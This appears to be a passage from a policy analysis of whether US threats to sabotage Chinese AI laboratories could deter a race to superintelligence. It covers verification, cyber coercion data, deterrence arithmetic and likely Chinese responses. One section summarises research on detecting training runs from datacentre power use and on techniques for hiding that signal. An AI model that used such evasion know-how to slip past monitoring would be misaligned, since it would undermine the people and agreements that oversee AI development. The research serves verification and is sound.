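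Outsiders can also overestimate Chinese progress, as an early headline about Kimi K3 did in July 2026. Government tests can correct such mistakes, but Washington has often been slow to assess even the models that anyone can download. *Red Lines*, a CNAS report (Remler, 2026), found that the Commerce Department had published only three assessments of Chinese models as of June 2026, all of them weeks or months late. It calls for assessments within 72 hours of a model's release. The government published its Kimi K3 tests within days of that headline, which suggests it is getting faster. But testing would not help with a model that a laboratory had not released.

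### How far ahead internal models are

OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it in 2023. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, all from 2026, also appear to have been used internally before release, according to the updated text of *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025). It is less clear how long those models stayed in-house. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) warns that outsiders may find the most advanced unreleased models especially hard to assess.

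Six months is about as long as the gap between the two countries' AI models. Suppose released Chinese models trail released American ones by seven months. If American companies hold their best models back for two months and a Chinese laboratory holds its best back for six, the real gap is only three months (7 + 2 − 6). An analyst who looked only at releases would put the American lead at more than twice its real size.

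Chinese companies now have strong commercial reasons to release their models quickly, and many publish the weights. But a company whose model could do AI research might keep it to itself. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 researchers who clearly answered the question expected laboratories to keep such models internal, and only 20% expected public release. The sample is small, but the incentive is obvious, since the model would speed up the company's own work. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that such use shapes the pace of later progress in ways that outsiders cannot examine. Washington could therefore lose the evidence it gets from public releases when it most needed that evidence.

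### A false alarm and a missed warning

In Arnold's example, China stockpiles advanced chips for a nationwide cloud computing service, but American analysts conclude that a laboratory is preparing a decisive training run. Satellite images might not distinguish the two projects, because both need large buildings, cooling and power. If the president ordered sabotage, American operators could damage a service that hospitals and banks relied on while the leading laboratory carried on elsewhere. China might retaliate, and its leaders would have learned that the United States might attack even harmless projects.

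In Arnold's opposite case, American spies fail to notice a powerful new architecture. The laboratory might train the model in an existing data centre without any unusual purchases, keep it in-house and go on releasing ordinary models. Officials in Washington would still believe China was months behind. By the time the new model's effects became visible, it would be too late to stop the laboratory from building it.

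Unless their intelligence improves, officials can reduce false alarms only by missing more real threats, and the reverse. If five of 100 suspicious projects are really close to a breakthrough, a sensitive alarm might catch four of them but also go off for 20% of the harmless projects. Washington would then get 23 alerts, 19 of them false. A stricter alarm might go off for only 5% of the harmless projects but catch just two of the dangerous ones, and about five of its seven alerts would still be false. These figures are invented, but false alerts will outnumber real ones whenever dangerous projects are rare and the signs are ambiguous.

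Which error is worse depends on how quickly superintelligence would arrive. Arnold thinks China could gain global dominance if the United States missed a warning. Michael Mazarr of RAND, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects "a thousand incremental steps" and uneven progress across fields, so that no single moment would give one country total control. If he is right, the United States would lose some time by missing a warning, while an unnecessary attack could still start a war, so a president should usually wait. But leaders who shared Arnold's fear might not dare to wait. Mazarr and two colleagues warned that intense mutual scrutiny could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". The intelligence assessment that Stokes wants would at least make officials decide in advance how much evidence was enough.

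### Spies, inspectors and power meters

The best reply to Arnold is that agencies can get information from inside a laboratory. A large project employs many people who know whether it is going well, and some of them can be recruited, overheard or hacked. A recursion that lasted months would give spies many chances to notice it. Stuxnet's developers knew details about Natanz that even the international inspectors did not, so spies have penetrated a closed programme before. But Natanz was one plant with fixed equipment, whereas China has at least seven leading developers whose methods keep changing.

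Inspections could fill some of the gaps if China agreed to them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests cameras in data centres, information from equipment suppliers and checks for hidden rooms. Inspectors could also question implausible claims, such as a leading AI company saying it had used $1 billion of computing for weather simulations.

Power meters might also reveal a large training run. During such a run, the chips alternate about once a second between heavy calculation and a lighter phase in which they exchange results. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method for detecting this rhythm in a whole facility's electricity supply, using a meter that takes at least two readings a second. In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of training runs that nobody had tried to hide, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

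They then tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm. The most successful, which drastically varied the amount of work in each cycle, escaped detection in up to 73% of five-minute observations. Over a full day, the detection method still caught at least 87% of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In small-scale tests, hiding the rhythm also increased the computing needed to train an equally good model by 93% to 267%.

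These results come from a computer model of a data centre, and other work with a similar rhythm can set off the alarm. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an estimate that about 500 data centres worldwide have a capacity above 10 megawatts. If inspectors metered them all and ran one test a day at each, a 0.1% false-alarm rate would produce a false alarm every two days on average. That is manageable if an alarm leads to a visit, but not if it leads to an attack. Inspectors also couldn't meter sites they didn't know about, and meters cannot show what a model will be able to do.

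### Three candidate red lines

| Red line | Can outsiders see a breach? | Can Washington state it? | Can inspectors verify compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A training run above an agreed size | Partly, because large sites are visible but their work is not | Yes, as a number of calculations | Fairly well at declared sites, poorly at hidden ones |
| Fully automated AI research | Rarely, without a source inside the laboratory | Roughly, because people and AI share the work | Only with access to staff, code and records |
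| Military use of advanced AI | Sometimes, through contracts, patents or combat | Only if it names particular uses | Hardly, because armed forces guard their systems |

The size of a training run is the most practical of these, and Abecassis favours early limits on chips and computing for similar reasons. But size is an imperfect measure of danger, as DeepSeek's efficiency showed. Better algorithms would let developers do more with a permitted run, so governments would have to keep lowering the limit. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden capacity becomes intractable as the limit falls, because smaller facilities are harder to tell apart from ordinary buildings.

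Automated research is much closer to what MAIM's supporters fear, but power meters would probably do little to help detect it. Automated researchers would spend much of their time running existing models and doing small experiments. Kimpson and colleagues treat a similar mix as innocent background activity when they look for a large training run.

Military use is too broad a category to forbid, since both countries' armed forces already use commercial models. Procurement records that Remler cites show Chinese forces adopting models from Alibaba and DeepSeek, in some cases for intelligence work. American forces reportedly used Anthropic's Claude to help with targeting in Iran in 2026. A narrower line is easier to state, such as the commitment both governments have made to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. But it would be very hard to verify and would not stop anyone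 from developing superintelligence.

A vague red line is also a problem for a government that wants to obey it. Suppose Washington warned Beijing not to let any laboratory get "close to superintelligence". A Chinese official would have to turn this into instructions, deciding, for example, whether a laboratory where AI already wrote 60% of the code could go to 80%. The official could stop all advanced work, which might be far more than Washington wanted, or let it continue and hope that American analysts agreed it was allowed. A laboratory that did hold back would have no agreed way to prove it, and a false alarm could still lead to an attack. If the limit were instead on the size of training runs, engineers could work out whether a run was allowed before starting it.

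Hendrycks and Khoja agree that a threshold like "AGI" means too little to guide anyone. They would start with somewhat ambiguous limits and clarify them through continuing talks. The new incident channel might be useful for those talks, although it is meant mainly for accidents. But American negotiators could not clarify a limit that their own government had not chosen.

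## Would Beijing believe a US threat?

Even if Washington had chosen a red line and could see when a Chinese laboratory crossed it, Chinese leaders would still have to believe that an American attack would follow and do serious damage. Lonergan and Poznansky (2023), in *Are We Asking Too Much of Cyber?*, point out that threats of every kind often fail, including threats of sanctions and bombing. Their examples include Barack Obama's "red line" of 2012 against Syria's use of chemical weapons and Trump's "fire and fury" warning to North Korea in 2017. Threats of cyber attack have an added difficulty, because explaining how the attack would work can stop it from working.

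### Why it is hard to name the target

A government can test a missile in public to make others fear its arsenal, and the remaining missiles will work just as well afterwards. Neuman and Poznansky (2016), in *Swaggering in Cyberspace*, contrast this with a threat to hack a particular dam's flood gates. The dam's operators would probably strengthen the system or disconnect it from the internet, which would make the threat empty. Chinese engineers would do much the same if American officials announced that they could get into the cooling system of a named data centre.

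Officials could instead keep the method secret and say only that the United States can stop dangerous AI projects, much as Hendrycks and colleagues suggest. But Washington could say this even if it had no access to any Chinese laboratory, so Chinese leaders would learn little from it. Even a vague warning would give laboratories a reason to search their networks.

Chinese leaders would have good reason to doubt a general US threat to sabotage their AI programmes. Borghard and Lonergan (2019), in *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation*, explain that a bomb will destroy a factory as easily as an aircraft hangar, whereas malware written for one version of a program may have no effect on the next. Attackers need access to the particular target and often tools made for it. Gathering the necessary intelligence may take 100 times as much time and effort as the operation itself.

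Access and tools also expire. In January 2019 General Paul Nakasone, then the head of Cyber Command, said that bombs stay useful for five to 15 years, but that his command's capabilities "rarely last 6 months, let alone 6 years". If that is still true, a threat meant to restrain a Chinese laboratory for three years would need at least six sets of tools. AI may make new tools quicker to build, but a Chinese official could still reasonably doubt that the Americans had a working set at any particular time.

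Using the access usually destroys it, which Borghard and Lonergan call the "use it and lose it" quality of cyber operations. The attacker loses a source of intelligence as well as a weapon. The loss of intelligence would be unusually serious with an AI laboratory, because access to its network may be Washington's only way of knowing how close the laboratory is to a breakthrough. After a failed attack, the president could know less about the project than before.

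### How often cyber operations have won concessions

Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness built a public dataset of cyber operations between rival states, and three publications report how often the target gave way. Their 2018 book found an observable concession in 5.7% of 192 episodes, according to *Cyber Strategy*, a review of the book in Comment Central. *The Myth of the Cyber Offense* (Valeriano and Jensen, 2019) counted 272 operations between 2000 and 2016. A later Modern War Institute article by Maness, Valeriano, Jensen and two colleagues describes a version of the dataset that runs to 2020.

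| Publication | Operations or episodes | Share with a concession | Approximate number of concessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 book, quoted in Comment Central | 192 | 5.7% | 11 |
| Valeriano and Jensen | 272 | 4% | 11 |
| Modern War Institute | 433 | 2.8% | 12 |

The number of concessions barely changes while the number of operations more than doubles, so the fall in the percentage seems to come mostly from adding operations that produced no concessions.

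The few successes are also modest. Valeriano and Jensen describe the 11 concessions in their paper as temporary at best. Most were associated with long American counterespionage campaigns, usually against China or Russia. In every case the attacker combined cyber operations with other tools, such as negotiations, sanctions or military threats. For example, the Obama administration retaliated covertly against Chinese hacking while negotiating a 2015 agreement to limit the theft of commercial secrets.

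The reviewer for Comment Central called the book's 5.7% figure misleading, and there are good reasons to treat it with caution. Of the 272 operations in the 2019 paper, 148 were espionage, which usually seeks information rather than a concession. If all 11 concessions came from the other 124 operations, the success rate would be about 9%, which is still low. The data's coverage is also a problem. *Invisible Digital Front* (2017), a study of cyber attacks in the wars in Ukraine and Syria, observed that the few existing datasets favoured massive attacks over the far more common small ones. Including more small attacks would probably lower the success rate further.

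A more serious limitation is that the researchers counted operations, while deterrence depends on threats. If Chinese leaders once dropped a plan for fear of an American cyber attack, there may have been no operation to count. The figures are good evidence that cyber operations seldom make a rival change course, but weaker evidence about what a threat can do. They apply best to what Schelling called compellence, and a threat against laboratories already at work would be an example of it.

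Washington could combine such a threat with its existing chip restrictions, either tightening them or offering to relax them if a laboratory stopped. But relaxing them would also help other Chinese developers.

### Would a cyber attack start a war?

Chinese leaders would also have to judge whether an American president would accept the risk of retaliation. Past cases suggest the risk is usually small. Valeriano and Jensen found that only 89 of the 272 operations led to a cyber response within a year, and that 54 of those responses were minor, such as defaced websites. (They also give 89 as the number of disruptive operations, so one of the figures may be a mistake.) Borghard and Lonergan identify only two cases in which a government answered hackers with military force. The United States used drones against the Islamic State's hackers in 2015, and Israel bombed Hamas's in 2019. Unlike China,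 neither group could do much to escalate.

Researchers have also studied the question by experiment. In the Atlantic Council's *What Do We Know About Cyber Escalation?* (2019), Jensen and Valeriano describe a survey in which 1,000 adults each from the United States, Russia and Israel recommended a strategy for a crisis between two fictional countries with nuclear weapons, a territorial dispute and a history of recent crises. The researchers varied whether a cyber incident had set off the crisis and whether respondents could choose a cyber response. They concluded that cyber operations usually offer a way out of a crisis, since even people with more aggressive attitudes tended to avoid military force when they had a cyber option. In an earlier online experiment with 800 people, reported in the political science blog The Monkey Cage (2018), respondents chose to limit escalation about 43% of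 the time, although this seemed to depend on the type of government involved.

Wargames with officials are less reassuring. Jensen and Valeriano cite Jacquelyn Schneider's study of games played between 2011 and 2016, in which government officials used offensive cyber capabilities only after conventional military strikes. The officials worried that using these capabilities would increase the risk of nuclear war. A president who sabotaged a Chinese laboratory in peacetime would be using a cyber attack much earlier than those officials were willing to. Attitudes may have changed since 2016, because US forces have used cyber operations in several conflicts, but mostly to support armed attacks.

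The Institute for Defense Analyses, which does research for the US government, disputes the idea that cyber operations calm a crisis. Its paper says advocates of this view are extrapolating from studies not designed to test cyber operations during a military crisis. The version published by the Atlantic Council, *What Do We Know about Cyber Operations During Militarized Crises* (2022), warns of serious harm when some characteristics of cyber operations combine with the pressures of a crisis. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) argues that if cyber capabilities do create new risks of escalation, those risks would be most likely to appear in a crisis between the United States and China. Sabotage of a laboratory that seemed close to superintelligence would probably happen during such a crisis, or start one.

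The evidence of restraint is of limited use to Washington. According to Borghard and Lonergan, cyber attacks rarely escalate partly because they do limited and often temporary damage. The 2015 attack on Ukraine's power companies, for example, cut off 225,000 customers for several hours and killed nobody. A minor disruption of a Chinese data centre might well pass without serious retaliation. Beijing could therefore easily believe that Washington would attempt one, but would have little reason to fear it. Beijing would fear an attack that set its work on superintelligence back by a year, but the past cases do not show that Washington could carry one out without serious retaliation. Borghard and Lonergan expect the greatest danger when the stakes are high and a government that wants to escalate lacks a suitable cyber option, because it may then turn to military force.

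### Signals that a rival might understand

Governments can send a message despite the secrecy of cyber weapons. Neuman and Poznansky suggest that a government with many such weapons could give one up by privately telling its rival about an undiscovered flaw in the rival's systems while stating its demand. The rival could repair the flaw, but would learn that the sender was skilled, was willing to sacrifice something valuable, and probably had other weapons at least as good. Revealing a more valuable flaw would show that the sender cared more about the dispute.

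An American official could make a threat by revealing to Beijing a flaw in a Chinese AI laboratory's systems. The Chinese government could then order the laboratory to stop without publicly admitting that it had given in. But Neuman and Poznansky warn that revealing one flaw may expose others that rely on the same way in, and that the rival may misunderstand the message. Chinese engineers might conclude that they had seen the best the Americans had. The method also requires a large stock of flaws, because American operators with only three ways into a laboratory would give up a third of them to make one threat.

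Neuman and Poznansky expect this kind of pressure to work mainly on smaller issues. They point out that the United States would not give up Hawaii to avoid a blackout. A government that expected superintelligence to decide the balance of power would consider its AI project closer in importance to Hawaii than to a trade dispute.

Another way to signal is to let a past operation become known. *What a U.S. Operation Against Russian Trolls Predicts About Escalation in Cyberspace* (Borghard, 2019) discusses a Cyber Command operation in the autumn of 2018 against the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that spread propaganda online. The Washington Post reported the operation a few months later. In June 2019, according to Jensen and Valeriano, the United States revealed that it had placed malware in Russia's electricity grid to deter interference with American interests. This is a closer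 parallel to a threat against a laboratory than the later operations in Iran and Venezuela, because the United States was threatening civilian systems of a nuclear power in peacetime. It also shows that a government can reveal that it has access without saying exactly where. But Russia continued to hack American targets, and in 2020 the United States discovered that Russian intelligence had got into several federal departments through software made by SolarWinds.

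CNAS (2025) argues that covert cyber operations will not register with Xi Jinping unless the US government accompanies them with clear public statements. Its argument concerns deterring Chinese hackers, but applies equally to sabotage that a laboratory's engineers mistake for an ordinary fault. If Trump claimed responsibility, the message would be clear, but Xi would find it harder to back down without appearing weak and would lose the private way out that Neuman and Poznansky value.

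Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign, is one of the best examples of a hidden capability that a rival understood. The hackers broke into American infrastructure and, as War on the Rocks explains, are holding their disruptive effects in reserve. A speaker on a Lawfare podcast said that the Chinese armed forces usually make preparations of this type, whereas the Ministry of State Security tends to do the spying. The hackers presumably wanted to stay hidden, but their discovery has made American officials take the danger of disruption seriously. Removing the intruders does not fully remove that danger, because nobody can be sure of having found them all. CSIS's *Why China Is Now a Peer Competitor to the United States* makes this point about Salt Typhoon, a separate Chinese spying campaign against American telephone companies, noting that two years after its discovery the United States still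 could not say confidently that the hackers were out.

Volt Typhoon is evidence that a cyber threat can keep some of its force after the target learns of it. A Chinese laboratory that found American malware might likewise fear that there was more. But Washington could not clearly tell from the Volt Typhoon intrusions what it was supposed to do. A discovered intrusion can show that a rival has prepared an attack without showing what would trigger it.

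### Whether Washington would go through with it

Volt Typhoon also gives an American president a reason to hesitate, because China might respond to sabotage in Hangzhou by disrupting infrastructure in the United States. RUSI's *Typhoons in Cyberspace* describes China's move from stealing secrets to preparing to disrupt Western infrastructure as the most significant change in the cyber threat in well over a decade. According to CSIS, Chinese hackers have penetrated American energy, transport and water systems, and Volt Typhoon has also reached US military installations overseas.

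Iran has shown on a smaller scale what Chinese retaliation could look like. *Changing China's Cyber Calculus* (Segal and Ferren, 2026) reports that attacks hit water and wastewater utilities in at least 12 states in July 2026. Operators in several states reportedly lost control of equipment, and water pressure fell. In August, The Telegraph reported that Iranian hackers had shut down a British power plant for four days. Iran has far fewer resources than China, and the United States had gone to war with it in February. These attacks did not cause a national emergency, but they make it harder to believe that China could do no damage in response.

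Matthew Ferren, who worked on Joe Biden's 2023 cybersecurity strategy, examined American attempts to deter Chinese hacking for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank, in January 2026. *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy Fundamentally Misunderstands China's Threat* argues that American operations cannot disrupt Chinese hacking for long. Access to Chinese networks is scarce, partly because the Chinese government filters traffic crossing its borders, imposes security rules on network operators and buys more of its technology at home. When American operators disable one group's equipment, Chinese hackers shift their work to another provider.

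Ferren is even more doubtful about deterrence. Washington drew a red line around intellectual property theft in 2015, and more recently around intrusions into civilian infrastructure, but he says neither held. If he is right about the 2015 line, even one of the better examples of American cyber coercion lost its effect. He thinks China would change its behaviour only if it faced consequences outside cyberspace, such as sanctions or loss of market access, and he sees little evidence that American leaders are willing to impose them.

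A small piece of evidence from Trump's first administration suggests he worried that cyber operations could draw him into a war. Valeriano and Jensen quote Bob Woodward's account of Trump telling his homeland security adviser, Tom Bossert, "you and your cyber … are going to get me in a war". Trump has since praised cyber operations in public, so his view may have changed, but those operations were against countries much weaker than China.

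In *The Cyber Gap*, published by CFR in September, Ferren, Segal and Doshi conclude that American attempts to deter China have not changed its behaviour, and that offensive operations have disrupted individual campaigns without meaningfully reducing its capacity. They still want Washington to prioritise operations against Chinese hacking campaigns, along with sanctions, export controls and joint measures with allies. This position is somewhat more favourable to offence than Ferren's January article, though he had already accepted that offence had some limited uses.

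CFR's evidence is about hacking, which the United States has tolerated for years, but a president who tolerates espionage might still act to prevent a hostile superintelligence. The evidence about Chinese resistance applies more easily to AI. Ferren attributes China's persistence partly to the value it places on technological self-sufficiency, which is also a reason to keep developing AI.

Lonergan and Poznansky identify a further problem with choosing cyber attack because it demands little of the attacker. Leaders often use cyber tools to show that they are doing something while avoiding greater sacrifices, and a rival that knows this will doubt their determination. If a president called Chinese superintelligence a threat to American survival but threatened only a deniable attack whose damage engineers could repair, Beijing would notice the mismatch, especially if the Commerce Department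 was still approving chip sales.

The American lead in AI also weakens the threat. The United States has less to gain from slowing a rival that is already behind, and it could lose its lead in an exchange of attacks. A country that is behind has more reason to attack, because it may see sabotage as its last chance to avoid losing the race. Washington's threat would therefore be easier to believe if a Chinese laboratory were about to pull ahead.

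### When the threat would be real

A simple calculation shows how these considerations fit together. Washington has reason to attack if

p·d·V > q·R + E

where p is the chance that the sabotage succeeds, d is the delay in months if it does, and V is the value to Washington of each month of delay. On the other side, q is the chance that China retaliates, R is the cost of that retaliation, and E is the value of the access and intelligence that the attack uses up.

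Suppose that p is 0.4, d is 6, V is 10, q is 0.3, R is 60 and E is 3. These numbers, and all those derived from them, are illustrative, not estimates. The expected gain is 0.4 × 6 × 10 = 24 and the expected cost is 0.3 × 60 + 3 = 21, so Washington would attack. If p, the chance of success, were 0.3 instead, the gain would be 18, below the cost of 21, and a threat to attack would be a bluff. A change of 10 percentage points in p is therefore enough to turn a real threat into a bluff, and even the people planning the operation could not know p precisely.

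Chinese leaders would know it even less well, but they could reason in the same way. They could ignore the threat if they improved the laboratory's security enough to bring p below 0.35, or if the United States was comfortably ahead and valued each month of delay at less than 8.75.

Six months is a high estimate of the delay, since the hidden corruption in the earlier example delayed the laboratory by about two months. With a two-month delay, the expected gain falls to 8, and even an attack certain to succeed would bring a gain of only 20, less than the cost of 21.

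Washington can make a weak threat more believable by staking its reputation on it. When p is 0.3, the payoff from attacking is 3 lower than the payoff from doing nothing. If the president would lose more than 3 in credibility by backing down after a public warning, carrying out the threat becomes the better choice. Slantchev describes this as changing what a state stands to lose later. But the two failed red lines Ferren discusses suggest that American presidents have lost little by letting such warnings lapse, and a private warning would put even less at stake.

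### When the threat would work

Even a threat that Beijing believes may fail. Beijing has reason to hold back only if

c·p·d·W > G

where c is the probability it assigns to an American attack if it continues, W is what it loses for each month of delay, and G is what it gains by racing instead of holding back. The chance of success p and the delay d are the same as before, assuming that both governments estimate them in the same way.

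Let W be 10 and G be 40. If Chinese leaders are certain that the United States will attack, c is 1, and their expected loss is 0.4 × 6 × 10 = 24. That is less than the 40 they expect to gain, so even a completely credible threat does not deter them. To deter them, the delay would have to exceed 10 months, or 20 months if they thought an attack was only 50% likely.

| Chance of success (p) | Delay (d) | Washington's gain, against a cost of 21 | Would it attack? | Beijing's loss if certain of an attack, against a gain of 40 | Would it hold back? |
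|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2 months | 8 | No | 8 | No |
| 0.3 | 6 months | 18 | No | 18 | No |
| 0.4 | 6 months | 24 | Yes | 24 | No |
| 0.4 | 12 months | 48 | Yes | 48 | Yes |

The third row is the most dangerous. At a 40% chance of success, Washington has reason to attack once the delay exceeds 5.25 months, but Beijing has reason to stop only once it exceeds 10 months. If the delay falls between those figures, Beijing would not stop in response to a sincere American warning, and Washington would attack and risk retaliation, but the Chinese project would still continue.

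The second condition also shows why disclosure may not help. Suppose a vague threat makes Chinese leaders think an attack is 50% likely, so their expected loss is 0.5 × 0.4 × 6 × 10 = 12. American officials then reveal some of their access. Chinese leaders now think an attack is 90% likely, but their engineers close enough gaps to cut its chance of success to 0.2. The expected loss is slightly lower, at 0.9 × 0.2 × 6 × 10 = 10.8. Washington's expected gain from attacking also falls, to 12, which is well below its cost, so Chinese leaders would be wrong to think an attack had become more likely.

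Lonergan and Poznansky consider reassurance perhaps the hardest part of coercion. In the present example, suppose Chinese leaders thought there was a 40% chance that Washington would sabotage the laboratory even if it stopped the forbidden work. Stopping would then reduce the risk by only 60 percentage points, and the threat's weight would fall from 24 to 14.4. Chinese leaders might suspect this if they found American tools in Chinese networks.

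Washington can lower G, the gain from refusing, by asking for less. If it demanded that Chinese laboratories stop all advanced AI work, G would be very large. If it asked them only to give up fully automated AI research, as Hendrycks and Khoja would prefer, they could keep much of what they wanted and G might fall to 20. The six-month delay would then deter Beijing only if it thought an attack was more than 83% likely. That much confidence is a lot to expect when no American official has yet made the threat in public.

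## How China and other rivals might respond

In the calculations so far, Chinese leaders can either hold back or carry on. They could also protect their AI projects, hide them, finish them sooner, retaliate or offer to negotiate, and they would probably combine several of these. Washington has not made a threat, so there is no direct evidence of how they would respond. The best clues are their reactions to an American think tank, their complaints about American hacking, and steps China is already taking for other reasons.

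### What Beijing has said

Global Times, a tabloid owned by the Communist Party's main newspaper, attacked the CNAS report in an editorial in September 2026. It called talk of using armed force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism", pointed out that both countries have nuclear weapons, and promised that China "will not let this fantasy succeed". It also called for open international cooperation on AI. The editorial was about missiles and did not discuss cyber sabotage. Because the party controls the newspaper, the editorial shows what Beijing is content for foreigners to read. But Global Times often sounds harsher than Chinese diplomats, so the editorial does not show what Beijing has decided to do.

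Hu Xijin, a former editor of the newspaper who is now a commentator and does not speak for the government, went much further. On 4 September he wrote on Weibo, a Chinese social network, that China should treat a strike on its data centres as a declaration of war. According to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, he wanted China to respond by attacking American bases and data centres in the Asia-Pacific region, and then targets in the United States. One of his ideas was to fire an intercontinental missile with a conventional warhead at the United States, though American officers watching it approach would not know that the warhead was conventional. 愛傳媒's *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項* (2026) ("US Think Tank Lists 'Bombing Chinese AI Data Centres' as an Option") adds that he meant to prevent a war by convincing Americans that an attack would bring them heavy losses.

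On 13 September, a journal of the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, published an article on the dangers of AI by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security. His ministry runs China's main civilian intelligence service and its secret police. Chen named two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking that threatens China's critical infrastructure. He did not accuse anyone of using either model against China (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*).

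Chen's first concern was that hostile forces could use AI to spread rumours and undermine party rule. *中國國安部長警告：AI恐成為外國勢力 威脅共產黨統治*, an article in the US Chinese-language newspaper 世界新聞網, relays a New York Times report on how Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, interpreted this warning. Gao thought Chen was drawing a red line before the September talks with Washington: China would not give up control of its data or its political security for an international agreement. That line concerns foreign influence inside China. Chen did not say what would happen if someone attacked a Chinese AI laboratory.

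Chinese officials have, however, accused the United States of preparing for sabotage, though not specifically against AI. On 27 August the foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian said that the National Security Agency had hacked the National Time Service Center, which keeps China's standard time. He described this as pre-positioning for "large-scale sabotage", according to Global Times' *US statement lacks factual evidence and turns facts on their head* (2026). Lin was answering a question about American accusations of Chinese hacking, so he had a reason to change the subject. But his statement was official, and Beijing would probably interpret American malware in an AI laboratory the same way. *China rejects US cyber smear* (Feng, 2026) also cites an unnamed Chinese expert who says that hacking groups from the United States target Chinese AI companies, though this claim carries much less weight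 than Lin's.

Chinese scholars do not appear to have published a detailed reply to MAIM. The political economist Di Dongsheng comes closest. *China's AI Strategy* summarises him as saying that Americans pursue AI like a quest for divine enlightenment and fear that China will get there first, while China prefers specialised systems that bring practical returns. If Di is right, China might give up a race to superintelligence without sacrificing much. But Chinese leaders who did not believe in the race might conclude that Washington was using superintelligence as an excuse to hold back Chinese industry.

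Chinese readers may not see much of the American debate about rivalry. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* examined how Chinese outlets covered two Western texts, the scenario "AI 2027" and an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. US-China competition came up in 60% of the Chinese pieces about the scenario and only 18% of those about the essay, almost always in passing. One financial news provider translated nearly all of Amodei's essay but left out the paragraph that singled out the Communist Party as a threat. Chinese officials can read the originals, but Washington could not count on essays and think-tank reports to get a warning to the people who run Chinese laboratories.

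### Protect and disperse

A laboratory can make cyber sabotage harder by isolating its training network, buying equipment it trusts and spreading work over several sites. Chen's article recommends similar steps. According to *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险* in the Singaporean newspaper Zaobao, he wants China to close security gaps promptly and develop its own AI chips and software. He also wants faster construction of "East Data, West Computing", a programme that moves computing from the crowded east of the country to data centres in the west. The programme is mainly meant to secure land and electricity, but it also gives China more sites.

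Chinese security companies are also using AI for defence. In June 2026 Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, announced an AI agent that looks for software weaknesses and a system that defends networks automatically. In his speech, published by 新浪网 as *ISC.AI 2026 周鸿祎演讲全文* (2026), he called for a "Chinese Mythos". His partners include the chip designer Phytium and the operating system developer Kylin. Zhou was promoting his own products, so the speech shows what Chinese companies are trying to build but not how well it works.

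Extra sites could make an AI programme much harder to sabotage. Suppose a laboratory could finish a training run at any one of three sites, and American operators had a 40% chance of disabling each. If the attempts were independent, the chance of disabling all three would be about 6%. But if every site used the same flawed software, one attack might disable them all. Buying only from a few Chinese suppliers would make it harder for foreigners to tamper with equipment, but it could spread a single weakness across the industry.

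This protection would use up computing power, which China is short of. American machines have 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 leading AI supercomputers and Chinese ones have 15%, according to a UN report cited by Mint. China's government has spent well over $100 billion in recent years trying to catch up in chips. A laboratory that kept a second site in reserve, or replaced Nvidia chips with slower Chinese ones, would slow its own work. The United States could therefore gain some time just by threatening sabotage. But this would work only once, and China's AI industry would then be harder to sabotage and less dependent on American chips.

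### Conceal

Beijing could also tighten secrecy under laws it already has. On 11 September the commerce ministry said China had "sufficient means" under its Counter-Espionage Law to act against American espionage on Chinese companies (China Daily, *China firmly against US espionage activities*, 2026). Chen complained in his article that careless users were putting sensitive information into foreign AI products. A laboratory could ban those products, restrict its researchers' travel and stop publishing its best results, and none of this would look unusual in China.

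Analysts believe Chinese developers publish their model weights partly to spread Chinese technology and shape technical standards abroad. A laboratory that suddenly stopped publishing would lose some of that influence and might attract attention. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission, guessed that the work had become secret, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project. A careful Chinese laboratory would therefore keep releasing ordinary models while withholding its most advanced one.

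If China hid its AI projects, an American threat to sabotage them would be weaker because Chinese leaders could expect to get away with ignoring it. Complying would also be pointless, because Washington could not tell whether a hidden project had stopped.

### Speed up

A government that expects sabotage has a reason to finish its AI project sooner. Suppose a project faces a 5% chance each month of an attack that would ruin it. A 12-month project would have about a 54% chance of being completed (0.95 to the power of 12), and an eight-month project about 66%. A laboratory could save some of those four months by cutting safety tests, including tests that might reveal tampering.

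China wants to move fast on AI. Chen, as translated in Cowhig's *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026), calls AI the main arena of global technological competition and wants to mobilise resources across the whole country. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* reports that in June a cofounder of the Chinese developer Z.ai told Elon Musk that China would have a model on a par with Mythos before the end of the year. These statements are evidence of ambition, but neither man was reacting to a threat of sabotage, so they don't show how much faster China could move if it felt threatened.

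China might not be able to speed up its AI development much, because a laboratory short of chips cannot simply train its model sooner. The government could pool chips from several companies in one project, but that would undo the benefits of dispersal and give American operators a single target.

Theft is a quicker way to catch up. A Chinese laboratory that lost two months to sabotage could try to recover them by stealing from American competitors, which are ahead. Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer with ties to Chinese technology companies, was convicted this year of stealing 2,000 pages of documents about Google's AI and supercomputing infrastructure.

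A rival that responded by speeding up its AI project would do the most damage to American aims, because Washington would face the same danger sooner, from a laboratory that had tested its model less. China's Cyberspace Administration names loss of control as a core risk in an AI governance framework it released in September, but the framework is only guidance, and officials could easily ignore it for a project they considered vital.

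### Retaliate

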